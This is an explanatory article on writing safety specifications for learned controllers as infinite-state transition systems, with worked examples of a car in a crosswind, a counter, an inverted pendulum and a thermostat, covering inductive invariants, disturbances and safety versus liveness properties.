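# Safety Specifications for Learned Controllers Written as Infinite-State Transition Systems

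## Learned controllers and the transition systems that describe them

A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps the state of a physical system to a control action. It may steer a car or a drone, or set the dose of an insulin pump. One way to define safety for such a controller is to model the physical system and its surroundings as a transition system, with a set of states, a set of possible starting states, and a relation that defines which states can follow which. The writer of the specification marks some states as unsafe and requires that the controlled system never enter them. Positions, speeds and doses are real numbers, so the set of states is infinite, which causes much of the subject's difficulty.

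### A car in a cross-wind

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. In *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024), the plant is a car driving along a straight road 6 units wide in a crosswind of varying strength. Only the car's sideways movement matters, so the state consists of just four numbers: the wind speed, the car's distance from the centre line, its sideways velocity, and the last reading of a slightly inaccurate position sensor. A state has to contain everything on which the next step depends, and this one includes the old sensor reading because the controller compares each new reading with the one before. The controller is a three-layer neural network that takes the two readings and returns an action, which here is a change in sideways velocity.

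Time runs in steps. At each step the wind speed shifts, the car moves by its velocity plus the wind speed, the sensor takes a new reading, and the network's output changes the velocity. The plant and controller together form a closed loop, because every action changes the controller's next input.

The wind shift is a disturbance, a term that may take any value within a bound. Here the wind speed may shift by at most 1 per step, and the sensor may be off by at most 0.25. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road under any sequence of shifts and sensor errors within those bounds. The requirement doesn't involve probabilities, so unlikely sequences count as much as likely ones.

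### What a property of the network leaves out

Much research on verifying neural networks looks at the network alone. One property commonly verified is robustness, which *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a guarantee that small changes to an input cannot move the output by more than a stated bound. This is a sensible requirement for an image classifier, since a little noise in a photograph should not change its label.

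Robustness does very little to show that the car will stay on the road. A network that outputs 0 for every sensor reading is as robust as a network can be. But if the car starts at rest on the centre line and the wind speed rises to 1 and stays there, the car moves 1 unit sideways at every step. After four steps it is 4 units from the centre, past the road's edge at 3.

Daggitt and colleagues' safety proof rests on a different property. Let x be the current sensor reading and y the previous one, both at most 3.25 from the centre. The network's output plus 2x − y must then lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The formula looks arbitrary until one works out where the car goes next. Combining the equations of motion over two steps gives

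next position = (output + 2x − y) + (effect of sensor errors) + (wind shift).

The current sensor error counts twice in this sum and the previous one once, so together they contribute at most 0.75. The wind shift contributes at most 1. With the 1.25 allowed to the network, the total stays below 3, the distance from the centre line to the edge of the road. The network's bound of 1.25 is thus half the road's width minus the maximum contributions from wind and sensor error. On a narrower road, the same network would need to meet a stricter bound.

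The property even works against robustness. Suppose the previous reading was 0. If the current reading is 3.25 to one side, the output must be below −5.25; if it is 3.25 to the other, the output must be above 5.25. The output has to change by more than 10.5 while the input changes by 6.5. A network whose output never changed by more than its input could not satisfy the condition that the proof needs, though this does not by itself show that such a network would drive off the road.

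Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found the same gap in a more serious application, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The version of ACAS Xu they studied uses 45 neural networks to choose among five pieces of turning advice. Most verification work on these networks had dealt with single outputs, such as whether a network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Such proofs don't cover how the aircraft responds to the turn or what the networks advise a second later. Bak and Tran connected the networks to a simple model of flight with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. They still found near mid-air collisions, where the two aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. In one, the aircraft was already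 moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

Checks on the network can still be useful. Daggitt and colleagues eventually check a network, and so do Sirman and colleagues, whose network doses an antibiotic. Their check requires that the concentration already in the blood, plus the peak that the new dose would add, not exceed a toxic limit. But in both cases the condition being checked comes from the plant. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) therefore define safety for the whole loop, using an infinite-state transition system, and criticise earlier verification work for ignoring the environment in which the network runs.

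### States, transitions and trajectories

In its simplest form, an infinite-state transition system is a triple (X, X₀, f), in the notation of *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026). X is the set of states, each a vector of real numbers, X₀ is the subset of initial states, and f is a function that gives each state exactly one successor. In the cross-wind, a state has many successors, one for each possible shift of the wind. A specification with disturbances therefore replaces f with a transition relation, the set of all allowed pairs (state, next state). A trajectory is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and in which every consecutive pair belongs to the relation. A state is reachable if some trajectory passes through it.

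Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, illustrate these notions with a counter that runs from 0 to 3 and starts again. The counter has one state variable, an integer s, and three predicates, which are conditions that are true or false of a state or a pair of states. s′ is the value of s at the next step.

- Init: s = 0
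- Next: if s = 3 then s′ = 0, and if s ≠ 3 then s′ = s + 1
- Safe: 0 ≤ s ≤ 3

Init describes the initial states, Next is the transition relation, and Safe describes the safe states. From the initial state 0, Next leads to 1, 2, 3, and then back to 0, so there are only four reachable states, and one can inspect each of them.

In a system with finitely many states, a search like this always ends, because each round either finds a new state or finds none and stops. Peper and colleagues explain that this is why model checking, the exhaustive exploration of a model by computer, needs a finite-state model. The counter has infinitely many states, because its variable ranges over all the integers, but the search still ends because only finitely many of those states are reachable.

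The car's states cannot be checked one by one. From a single known state, a wind shift anywhere between −1 and 1 leads to a continuum of possible positions after one step. Checking a grid of values does not solve the problem, because a thousand values for each of the four state variables already make a trillion states, and the points between them remain unexamined. Verification tools therefore compute with whole sets of states. For example, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, enclose the possible states in boxes and propagate them through the controller and plant, making each box large enough to contain every state the real dynamics could produce.

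### A network inside the counter

Zhou and Tripakis then let a neural network decide when the counter resets. Init and Safe stay as they were, and Next splits into two predicates that must both hold:

- the controller part: a = f(s), where f is the network and a its output
- the environment part: if a ≥ 0 then s′ = 0, and if a < 0 then s′ = s + 1

The network passes the action a to the environment within a step, and a is not part of the state. Replacing a with f(s) leaves a relation between only s and s′, so the closed loop is also a transition system.

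Suppose the network outputs −1 at the states 0, 1 and 2, and outputs 1 at 3. The loop then counts as before, but the environment part no longer contains the number 3, and resetting in time now depends on the network. If the network outputs −1 at 3, the next state is 4, which is unsafe. Zhou and Tripakis point out that knowing every output is either −1 or 1 does not rule this out. One has to know which output goes with which state. The car example showed the same thing with real numbers. This is why their verification method, which checks the two parts of Next separately, has to carry information about states as well as actions from one check to the other.

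### Safety as unreachability

The unsafe set is the set of states that the closed loop must never reach. For the counter, these are all integers below 0 or above 3. For the car, they are all states whose position is more than 3 from the centre line. The closed loop is safe if no trajectory contains an unsafe state or, equivalently, if the reachable set and the unsafe set are disjoint.

Because the definition covers whole trajectories, the unsafe set can be simple. Kresse and colleagues mention a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to brake in time. Its current state is not unsafe, because it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the collision. The specification does not need to list such states, because if the loop can reach one, it can also reach the collision that follows, which the specification already forbids.

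Definitions of safety differ in how many steps they cover. *Closing the Loop* (2026) fixes the number of steps in advance and allows a different unsafe set at each step, which suits a task with an end. Zhu and colleagues set no limit, so simulation alone cannot establish safety under their definition, even from one starting state, because every simulated run has finitely many steps.

### Inductive invariants

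An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. To prove one without following trajectories for ever, one looks for an inductive invariant, a set of states that meets three conditions:

- it contains every initial state;
- every allowed transition from a state in the set leads to a state in the set;
- it contains no unsafe state.

If such a set exists, the loop is safe, because every trajectory starts in the set, each step keeps it there, and every state in the set is safe. The argument holds for any number of steps, but the only check it requires on the dynamics is that no single transition leaves the set. For the counter, the set {0, 1, 2, 3} works. It contains the initial state 0; the transitions lead from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 0; and all four states satisfy Safe.

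An invariant can be true without being inductive. Suppose that 10 is the only unsafe state of the plain counter. The condition s ≠ 10 holds in every reachable state, but it is not inductive, because 9 satisfies it and the successor of 9 is 10. The counter never reaches 9, but the check covers every state in the proposed set, reachable or not. We can repair the set by removing 9, then 8 because it leads to 9, and so on down to 4. The process stops there because only 3 could have led to 4, and 3 leads to 0. The integers outside the range from 4 to 10 form an inductive invariant. A condition can also be inductive but too weak to prove the requirement. The condition s ≥ 0 is inductive, but it admits 4, so it does not prove the original requirement that s stay between 0 and 3.

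For the car, "the position is at most 3 from the centre" is true of every reachable state if the network has the property that Daggitt and colleagues require. It is not inductive. A car at 2.9 with an outward velocity of 2 is still on the road, and in still air its next position is 4.9. The set has to exclude such states by relating position to velocity and wind. One that works, for a car that starts at rest on the centre line in still air with a sensor reading of 0, consists of the states in which

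- the position lies between −3 and 3,
- the last sensor reading is within 0.25 of the position, and
- position + velocity + wind speed lies strictly between −2 and 2.

The next position is the sum in the last line plus a wind shift of at most 1, so the car stays on the road. After the network has acted, the new value of that sum is (output + 2x − y) plus the effect of the sensor errors. This total is below 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 in size, so the new state is also in the set. The argument holds for all of the infinitely many states in the set and for every possible gust.

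Finding a suitable set is usually much harder than this. Sometimes computing the reachable states also produces one. If the set computed for one step lies inside the set for the previous step, further steps add no new states. Kresse and colleagues use this test to certify a controller for an unlimited number of steps, provided that the states computed up to that point avoid the unsafe set.

The method is decades older than learned controllers. Floyd proved programs correct by attaching assertions to points in a program and showing that each step preserves them. In the mid-1970s Leslie Lamport generalised this to programs with several processes in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, and Keller (1976), in *Formal Verification of Parallel Programs*, gave an induction principle that includes the assertion methods as special cases. Keller's more abstract model treated the point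 a program has reached and the data it holds together as one state, an idea that was not limited to software. By the 1990s researchers were applying it to physical systems. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Henzinger and others on reachability in hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. Zhu and colleagues describe their 2019 work as applying techniques developed for ordinary software to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

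## How a specification is written: the inverted pendulum

An inverted pendulum is a rod balanced on its lower end, with a motor at the base that can turn it either way. Without the motor, the rod falls over. Zhu and colleagues use an inverted pendulum to introduce their definition of safety. It is a good first example because its state consists of only two numbers: the angle η between the rod and the vertical, and the angular velocity ω, the rate at which that angle changes. The learned controller takes both as input and returns a single action a.

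### The eight parts

The definition is a tuple, an ordered list of parts: (X, A, S, S₀, Sᵤ, T[·], f, r).

| Part | Meaning | For the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| X | the variables | η and ω |
| A | the possible actions | real numbers, here torques of the motor |
| S | the states, meaning every way of giving the variables real values | all pairs (η, ω) |
| S₀ | the initial states | angle within ±20°, speed within ±20° per second |
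| Sᵤ | the unsafe states | angle at or beyond ±90°, or speed at or beyond ±90° per second |
| T[·] | the transition relation, with an open slot | the step formula derived below |
| f | the differential equation, which gives the rate of change of each variable | the effects of gravity and the motor |
| r | the reward for taking an action in a state | a score used in training |

The dot in square brackets marks the slot for the controller. While the slot is empty, the tuple doesn't determine how the pendulum moves, because nothing supplies the actions. Putting a controller π into the slot replaces the action a with π(s) and closes the loop. Zhu and colleagues call a specification with such a slot an environment context.

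The variables determine the set of states X, and f, the controller and the length of a time step determine the transition relation T. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves out X and T, reducing the definition from eight parts to six. *Closing the Loop* has no slot for a controller, because its tuple already includes the network. The reachable states are the same either way. The slot is useful for trying several controllers in one context, or one controller in several contexts.

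### From the equation of motion to a time step

The differential equation comes from mechanics. Let the pendulum have mass m and length l, with all of its mass at the top. Its resistance to turning is then ml², and this number times the angular acceleration equals the total torque. Gravity contributes mgl sin η, which is zero when the rod is upright and grows as it leans. The motor contributes a. *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses this equation for its pendulum, and dividing it by ml² gives the two rates that make up f(s, a):

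- rate of change of η = ω
- rate of change of ω = (g/l) sin η + a/(ml²)

The mass cancels out of the gravity term but not the motor term, so a heavy pendulum falls no faster than a light one of the same length, but the same torque accelerates it less.

A digital controller does not act continuously. It reads the state, chooses an action, holds that action for t seconds and then reads the state again. Zhu and colleagues turn the differential equation into a step with Euler's method, which treats the rates at the start of the interval as constant until its end. Each variable then changes by its rate times t:

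s′ = s + f(s, a)·t

For the pendulum this means

- η′ = η + ω·t
- ω′ = ω + ((g/l) sin η + a/(ml²))·t

The real rates change a little within the interval, so each step contains a small error. Substituting a = π(s) into these two lines gives the pendulum's transition relation.

### Two steps by hand

To get numbers, take m = 1 kg, l = 1 m and t = 0.1 s, the values in *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems*, and g = 9.81 m/s². For the controller, take the linear program

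a = −12.05η − 5.87ω,

which Zhu and colleagues synthesised as a simple stand-in for a pendulum network. The calculation below reads its angles in radians and its output as a torque in newton metres. The minus signs mean that the motor pushes against both the lean and the movement.

The calculation starts in a corner of the initial set, with the rod leaning 20° and moving outwards at 20° per second. In radians both numbers are 0.349. The controller's action is −12.05 × 0.349 − 5.87 × 0.349 = −6.26. Gravity contributes 9.81 × sin 20° = 3.36 in the other direction, so ω changes at a rate of −2.90 and falls by 0.29 over the tenth of a second. The angle grows by 0.349 × 0.1, or about 0.035. The next row of the table repeats the calculation from the new state.

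| Time | Angle η | Speed ω | Action a | Rate of change of ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.349 (20.0°) | 0.349 (20.0°/s) | −6.26 | −2.90 |
| 0.1 s | 0.384 (22.0°) | 0.059 (3.4°/s) | −4.97 | −1.30 |
| 0.2 s | 0.390 (22.3°) | −0.071 (−4.1°/s) | | |

After two steps the speed is negative, so the rod has started to swing back. It has also left the initial set, since 22.3° is more than 20°. The specification permits this, because S₀ only restricts where a trajectory begins. The initial set is therefore not an inductive invariant for this loop, so a proof requires finding a different set.

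### Choosing the initial and unsafe sets

Informally, the requirement is that the pendulum never falls over. The unsafe set Sᵤ only approximates this. It includes a rod passing through the upright at 100° per second, which has not fallen, and excludes a rod leaning at 89° and moving slowly, which has very nearly fallen. The specification also doesn't cover a pendulum released at 25°, because that state is outside the initial set S₀. The controller may well recover it, but safety under this specification doesn't depend on whether it does.

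The description of a specification can also stop matching its numbers when someone reuses it. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) takes its pendulum from Zhu and colleagues and gives the initial set as ±0.35 and the safe set as ±0.5, for both angle and speed. If the angles are in radians, these limits are about 20° and 29°. But the text describes failure as the pendulum dipping below the horizontal, which is at 90°, or moving at an unsafe speed. This mismatch is harmless because the numbers are stricter than the words. If the numbers had been looser, a correct proof could have certified a pendulum that had fallen over. A verification tool uses only the numbers, so it cannot detect either kind of mismatch.

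### The same controller in other contexts

A controller trained in one context may be used in another. Zhu and colleagues consider a pendulum that must not swing beyond ±30°, and pendulums heavier or longer than the one used in training. They also add an obstacle to a self-driving car's environment. In each case they change the specification and keep the network's weights the same.

The 30° limit enlarges Sᵤ without changing the dynamics. An obstacle also enlarges Sᵤ, by all the states in which the car would be touching it. Extra mass changes f but not Sᵤ. If two contexts have the same dynamics and initial set, but one has an enlarged unsafe set, a controller that is safe in that stricter context is also safe in the other, because its trajectories are identical and it has fewer states to avoid. A change of mass gives no such ordering, so safety results can't be reused in this way.

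The linear controller from the hand calculation illustrates this. If the mass rises from 1 kg to 1.3 kg, each radian of lean near the upright produces a corrective acceleration of 12.05/1.3 = 9.27, while gravity produces 9.81 in the opposite direction. The rod therefore no longer returns to the upright. As the lean grows, the motor's torque rises in proportion to the angle, while gravity's rises more slowly, in proportion to the sine of the angle. The two balance at about 33°. From the same starting corner, the rod slowly passes 30° within ten seconds and then settles towards 33°. That trajectory is safe under the 90° limit but unsafe under the 30° limit.

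A lighter pendulum can still be unsafe. When the mass is 0.25 kg, the first action of −6.26 has four times the effect it had at 1 kg, and after one step the rod is swinging back at 104° per second, which is unsafe even in the original context. The controller, which was strong enough for the 1 kg rod, is far too strong for this one because it cannot correct its action for another tenth of a second.

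The specification depends on what the action represents. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* treats the network's output as the angular acceleration to apply, not a torque. The mass therefore drops out of the equations, and a heavier pendulum would satisfy the same specification. For a real motor, this assumes that some component between the network and the motor adjusts the torque to the pendulum's mass.

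### Facts, requirements and assumptions

The equation of motion combines general facts, such as the strength of gravity and the way torque turns a mass, with the mass and length of a particular pendulum, which somebody has to measure. The unsafe set is a requirement that records what people want from the pendulum, so no measurement could show that 90° is the wrong limit.

Much of the rest of the specification consists of assumptions. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) and *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) both model a pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m. The 2025 model has a friction coefficient of 0.1 and a maximum motor torque of 6 newton metres, while the 2020 model has a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a maximum torque of 0.7 newton metres.

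The motor's torque limit determines which states any controller could recover from. When this rod is horizontal, gravity exerts a torque of 0.15 × 9.81 × 0.5, or about 0.74 newton metres. A motor with a limit of 6 newton metres can hold the rod still at any angle, but one with a limit of 0.7 can hold it only up to about 72°, so from rest at 80° the rod will fall whatever the network does. A specification that takes the mass and length from one model and the motor from the other looks equally plausible but has a different answer. The hand calculation above set no limit, and its first action, 6.26 newton metres, exceeds the 6 newton metre limit.

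Other assumptions have no symbol in the specification. The pendulum's specification assumes that the controller reads the true angle and speed, unlike the car in the cross-wind, whose sensor is inaccurate. It also assumes that the motor responds the instant the controller chooses an action and that the rod does not bend. The tuple is well-formed without these assumptions being written down, so they are easy to forget when applying a proof.

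The initial set S₀ is a requirement for the engineer, who must train the controller to cope with every state in it. It is also an assumption that the user will start the pendulum leaning no more than 20° and moving no faster than 20° per second. Enlarging S₀ makes the controller harder to train but the pendulum easier to use.

### Disturbances

Wind, friction and errors in the model all make the pendulum depart from f. Zhu and colleagues account for them by adding a disturbance d to the rate of change, so that a step becomes

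s′ = s + (f(s, a) + d)·t.

Like the wind shift in the car example, d is bounded but otherwise arbitrary. *Closing the Loop* also puts its perturbations inside the bracket that the time step multiplies.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) defines a system (X, X₀, U, f) whose inputs U can be either control actions or disturbances, and the notation does not distinguish them. If the inputs are control actions, the system is safely controllable when, from every initial state, at least one input sequence keeps it out of the unsafe set. If they are disturbances, the system is robustly safe when, from every initial state, every input sequence does so. A closed loop with a learned controller must be robustly safe, because the controller determines the actions and only the disturbances can still vary.

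*Rational Neural Network Controllers* (2023) includes this kind of uncertainty in its pendulum specification. It adds a term w to the rate of change of ω and requires that 0 ≤ 0.1² − w², which holds exactly when w is between −0.1 and 0.1. It also lets the length vary. If δ is 1 divided by the length, the condition (1/0.4 − δ)(δ − 1/0.6) ≥ 0 allows any length from 0.4 to 0.6, so one specification covers every pendulum in that range. The paper describes w as white noise, but the inequality only bounds w and does not assign probabilities to its values.

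When the hand calculation includes a disturbance d with the same bound of 0.1, the speed after the first step lies between 2.8° and 4.0° per second, depending on d, instead of being exactly 3.4° per second. After the second step, the angle lies between 22.3° and 22.4°, and the speed between −4.9° and −3.2° per second. The range of possible speeds has grown but not doubled, because the controller corrects more than half of the first disturbance's effect during the second step.

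A disturbance that keeps pushing in the same direction is more dangerous than one that varies. At 30°, the controller's torque exceeds gravity's by 12.05 × 0.524 − 9.81 × 0.5, or about 1.40. If d stays above 1.40, the rod ends up beyond 30°. This controller therefore cannot be proved safe under the 30° limit if the specification allows disturbances larger than 1.40. The corresponding threshold for 90° is 9.12.

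### Where the bounds come from

Zhu and colleagues assume that engineers can estimate tight upper and lower bounds on d while the system is running, by fitting a multivariate normal distribution. The data for such a fit are easy to obtain. Given a logged state, the action taken and the next state, the disturbance is whatever the model failed to predict:

d = (s′ − s)/t − f(s, a).

The mean and spread of many such values define the fitted normal distribution. This distribution has no upper or lower bound, so the engineer then has to choose where to cut it off.

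Suppose the cut-off is three standard deviations from the mean. If the disturbance is normally distributed, it exceeds the cut-off in 0.27 per cent of steps. There are ten steps a second, so this happens more than once a minute on average. With a cut-off of five standard deviations, it happens about once every two days. A larger cut-off makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out, and it makes the proof harder to find because the controller must withstand larger pushes.

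A single violation of the bounds on d does not necessarily topple the pendulum, but if it carries the state out of the invariant, the proof no longer covers that trajectory. The engineer has a guarantee that holds as long as d stays within its bounds, and a statistical estimate of how often it does. That may be enough for many purposes, but it is weaker than safety as the tuple defines it.

The estimate is also less reliable than the percentages make it seem. There will usually be no data five standard deviations out, so the figure of once in two days rests on the shape of the normal curve, not on observations. Real gusts last longer than a tenth of a second, so large values tend to come in runs, and a run in one direction is what pushes the rod over. Where d includes errors in the model, its size depends on the state, so a fit based on a pendulum that stayed within 10° of upright contains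 no information about the model's errors at 60°.

Logged values of d are better used to check a bound than to set one. If they come close to a bound that the engineer derived by other means, the bound is too tight. If they stay well inside it, they are some evidence that the bound holds under the conditions in which they were logged.

### Road curvature as a disturbance

Sometimes the bound has a better source. Zhu and colleagues also specify a lane-keeping system, whose controller has to keep a car centred between the lane markings. They treat the curvature of the road as a disturbance. The state describes the car's position and direction relative to the lane, so when the road bends, the car's relative direction changes even if the steering wheel does not move.

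The rate at which the lane turns is the car's speed divided by the bend's radius. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second through a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the lane turns by 20/500 = 0.04 radians per second, or 2.3° per second. At the same speed in a bend with a radius of 100 metres, it turns by 11.5° per second. A bound on curvature therefore determines which roads the proof covers. An engineer can take the bound from maps or road-building standards and state it explicitly, for example as "no bend tighter than 500 metres at this speed".

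A normal distribution would be a poor substitute here. If the data come from a motorway, most values lie close to zero and the fitted spread is small. An exit ramp with a 100-metre bend is then many standard deviations from the mean, so the fitted distribution gives it almost no probability, even though the car will meet the ramp every time its driver leaves the motorway.

Treating curvature as an arbitrary bounded term makes the specification too strict, because it allows the road to bend sharply left in one time step and sharply right in the next, which no road does. A controller that is safe on all real roads could fail this specification, though one that passes is safe on every road within the bound, to the extent that the rest of the model is accurate. The engineer can instead make curvature a state variable and bound how much it changes per step, as Daggitt and colleagues do with wind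 speed. This adds a dimension to the state space and a second bound that needs its own justification.

### The reward

The last part of the tuple, r, assigns a number to each pair of state and action. Shi and colleagues describe it as a feedback signal that guides the network's training. A typical reward for a pendulum might be highest when the rod is upright and still. The reward influences which controller training produces. But the definition of a trajectory uses S₀ and T, and the definition of safety adds Sᵤ, so changing r after training doesn't affect whether the controller is safe. *Closing the Loop* defines its closed loops without a reward.

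A large penalty for falling is not a reliable substitute for an unsafe set, because the usual training objective is an expected value and discounts later rewards. A fall that happens in one run out of 10,000 contributes only a ten-thousandth of its penalty, and a slightly better posture in all the other runs can make up for it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty of 1,000 for a fall after 50 seconds counts as less than 7 at the start. Under the specification, that one late fall makes the controller unsafe. Conversely, a controller that holds the rod at a steady lean of 25° would earn a poor reward at every step but could still be safe.

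## What the definitions can and cannot express

An unsafe set can describe any condition on the state variables at a single moment, including one that relates the variables to one another. If a car should stay at least two seconds behind the car in front, the unsafe states are those in which the gap is less than twice the speed, so a gap of 50 metres is safe at 20 metres per second but unsafe at 30. The condition can also contain an exception, such as "no train within 10 metres of a crossing unless the gate is down". Engineers can combine several requirements by taking the union of their unsafe sets, as Zhu and colleagues do with the pendulum's angle and speed.

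Many requirements depend on the past as well as the present, for example on what the controller did a step ago or how long something has been going on. Positions and speeds alone don't contain that information, so the usual remedy is to add it to the state.

### Adding memory to the state

Suppose a car must never brake hard in two consecutive steps, where hard braking means an acceleration below −4 metres per second squared. The engineer adds a counter b to the state and puts all states with b ≥ 2 in the unsafe set. The counter increases by 1 after a step with hard braking and returns to 0 after any other step. If the car starts with b = 0 and its accelerations are −5, −2, −5 and −6, then b becomes 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the fourth step violates the rule.

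*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a general account of such requirements. It defines a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a system has the property if all its sequences belong to the set. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy it. The braking rule is a safety property because nothing the car does later can undo two hard steps in a row. In principle, an engineer can turn any safety property into an unsafe set by recording the entire history in the state and marking as unsafe every history that can no longer satisfy the property, though a few extra variables are often enough.

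Lamport's earlier formal definition of safety assumed that repeating a state makes no difference. Alpern and Schneider drop this assumption so that their definition includes rules about successive states. The assumption matters for the braking rule because if every step appeared twice in a recording, one step of hard braking would count as two. For the same reason, the rule changes meaning when an engineer halves the time step. A rule stated in seconds, such as "no hard braking for longer than 0.2 seconds", avoids this problem.

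A specification also needs memory to model delays. The pendulum's specification assumed that the motor responds instantly. To model a delay of one time step, the engineer adds a variable for the latest action, which the motor applies one step late. A delay of three steps needs three such variables. With a one-step delay, suppose the 1 kg rod and linear controller start at 20° and 20° per second, with a stored action of 0. Only gravity acts during the first tenth of a second, so the speed rises to 39° per second. The rod leans as far as 28.4° before it turns back, compared with 22.3° without the delay.

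Both trajectories are safe under the 90° limits. But Zhu and colleagues' stricter context limits the angle to 30° and the speed to 30° per second. No controller can satisfy that specification with this delay, because gravity pushes the speed past the limit before the first action takes effect.

A timer is a variable that grows at a rate of 1. Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* uses one in a model of a railway crossing. A train sends a signal when it is 1,000 metres away, and a controller must then lower the gate. The timer measures how long the controller has taken so far. The gate must be fully closed whenever the train is within 10 metres. The train travels at up to 50 metres per second, so it can cover the 990 metres in 19.8 seconds. The gate takes 10 seconds to close, turning through 90° at 9° per second, so the controller has at most 9.8 seconds to react.

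### Modes, continuous time and sequences

Some systems follow different equations at different times. For example, a room cools while its heater is off and warms while the heater is on. An ordinary transition relation can encode this with an extra variable and a case distinction, but a hybrid automaton shows it more clearly. It is a graph in which each node is a mode with its own differential equation, and each edge is a possible switch between modes. Henzinger's example is a thermostat that starts in the mode Off with the temperature x at 20 degrees.

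| Mode | Rate of change of x | May stay in this mode while | May switch when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | −0.1x | x ≥ 18 | x < 19 |
| On | 5 − 0.1x | x ≤ 22 | x > 21 |

The conditions in the last column allow a mode switch, while those in the column before it force one. The heater therefore comes on between 18 and 19 degrees, but the model does not specify the exact temperature. Each state consists of a mode and a temperature. A transition either switches the mode instantly or follows the current mode's equation for any length of time, so the automaton is an infinite-state transition system like the earlier ones.

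For the requirement "the heater is never on above 21.5 degrees", the unsafe set contains every pair of the mode On and a temperature above 21.5. The thermostat violates this requirement because it may keep heating until 22. The requirement "the temperature never falls below 18" holds only because the model has no states below 18 degrees. A pair counts as a state only if it satisfies the condition for staying in its mode. In hybrid automata this condition is called an invariant, which is easily confused with an inductive invariant. An engineer who writes a safety requirement into this condition has assumed the requirement, so any proof of it is circular.

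A related mistake can make a model safe by stopping time. Suppose the heater could switch on only below 17 degrees. At 18 degrees, the system could neither stay in Off nor leave it, so time could not advance and the system could not reach an unsafe state. Henzinger therefore distinguishes automata in which time can always continue, and notes that real-time systems can only be built from these.

Differential dynamic logic expresses requirements on continuous motion as formulas. In the version that Platzer (2025), in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*, describes, a hybrid program α combines assignments, choices and differential equations, and the formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of α. One of his examples concerns a car at position x with speed v, which must not pass a point m:

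b > 0 ∧ A < 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x) ∧ v² ≤ 2(−A)(m − x) → [(a := A ∪ a := −b); {x′ = v, v′ = a}] x ≤ m

The part in square brackets lets the car choose either of two accelerations, A or −b, and then follow the equations of motion for any length of time. Because a run may end at any moment, "after every run" covers all moments, including those between a digital controller's readings. The part before the arrow assumes that both accelerations slow the car down and that the car can stop within the distance to m using either one. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop if b is 5 metres per second squared, but 100 metres if A is −2. If m is 50 metres away, the assumptions fail and the formula guarantees nothing.

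This kind of formula suits learned controllers because it doesn't specify how the car chooses. Any controller that makes one of the permitted choices is safe. Control envelopes extend this idea.

Linear temporal logic describes sequences of steps with operators such as "always", "next", "until" and "eventually". Its basic statements are simply true or false. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, use an extension, linear temporal logic modulo theories, in which the basic statements can be conditions on numbers. The braking rule then takes one line:

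always (a < −4 → next (a ≥ −4))

The formula needs no counter, but a verification tool can construct one from it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result that every safety formula in linear temporal logic has a finite automaton that recognises exactly the finite beginnings of runs after which the formula can no longer be satisfied. For the braking rule, the automaton only needs to store whether the last step was hard and whether a violation has occurred, the same information that b records. Adding the automaton's state to the plant's state turns the rule into an ordinary unsafe set. For safety requirements in discrete time, temporal logic is thus easier to write and read but doesn't express anything that extra variables could not.

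None of these notations ensures that a requirement is realizable, meaning that some controller can satisfy it however the environment behaves. They also do not make proofs automatic, because hybrid systems verification is undecidable (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026).

### Progress

A controller can meet a safety requirement without doing its job. A car that starts at rest and never moves always satisfies Platzer's requirement. Likewise, a network that always recommended a dose of zero would pass the toxic-limit check that Sirman and colleagues apply to their antibiotic controller, provided that the drug level in the patient's blood started below the limit.

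The requirement that the car eventually arrives is what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. A car that has stood still for a day may still set off, so no finite recording can show that it never arrives. No unsafe set can therefore express the requirement. To rule out a car that never moves, the set would have to contain a state that the car reaches after finitely many steps, but the car could still arrive from that state.

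Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "stay on the road until you arrive, and do arrive" splits into "do not leave the road before arriving" and "arrive". In general, the safety part forbids every finite beginning that is beyond repair, meaning that no continuation of it satisfies the original property. The liveness part requires that a sequence either satisfy the original property or have a beginning beyond repair. Every finite beginning has a continuation that meets the liveness part, because the beginning is either still repairable or already beyond repair. A sequence that meets both parts has no beginning beyond repair, so it must satisfy the original property. An unsafe set can therefore capture the safety part of any requirement, but the liveness part needs a different kind of condition.

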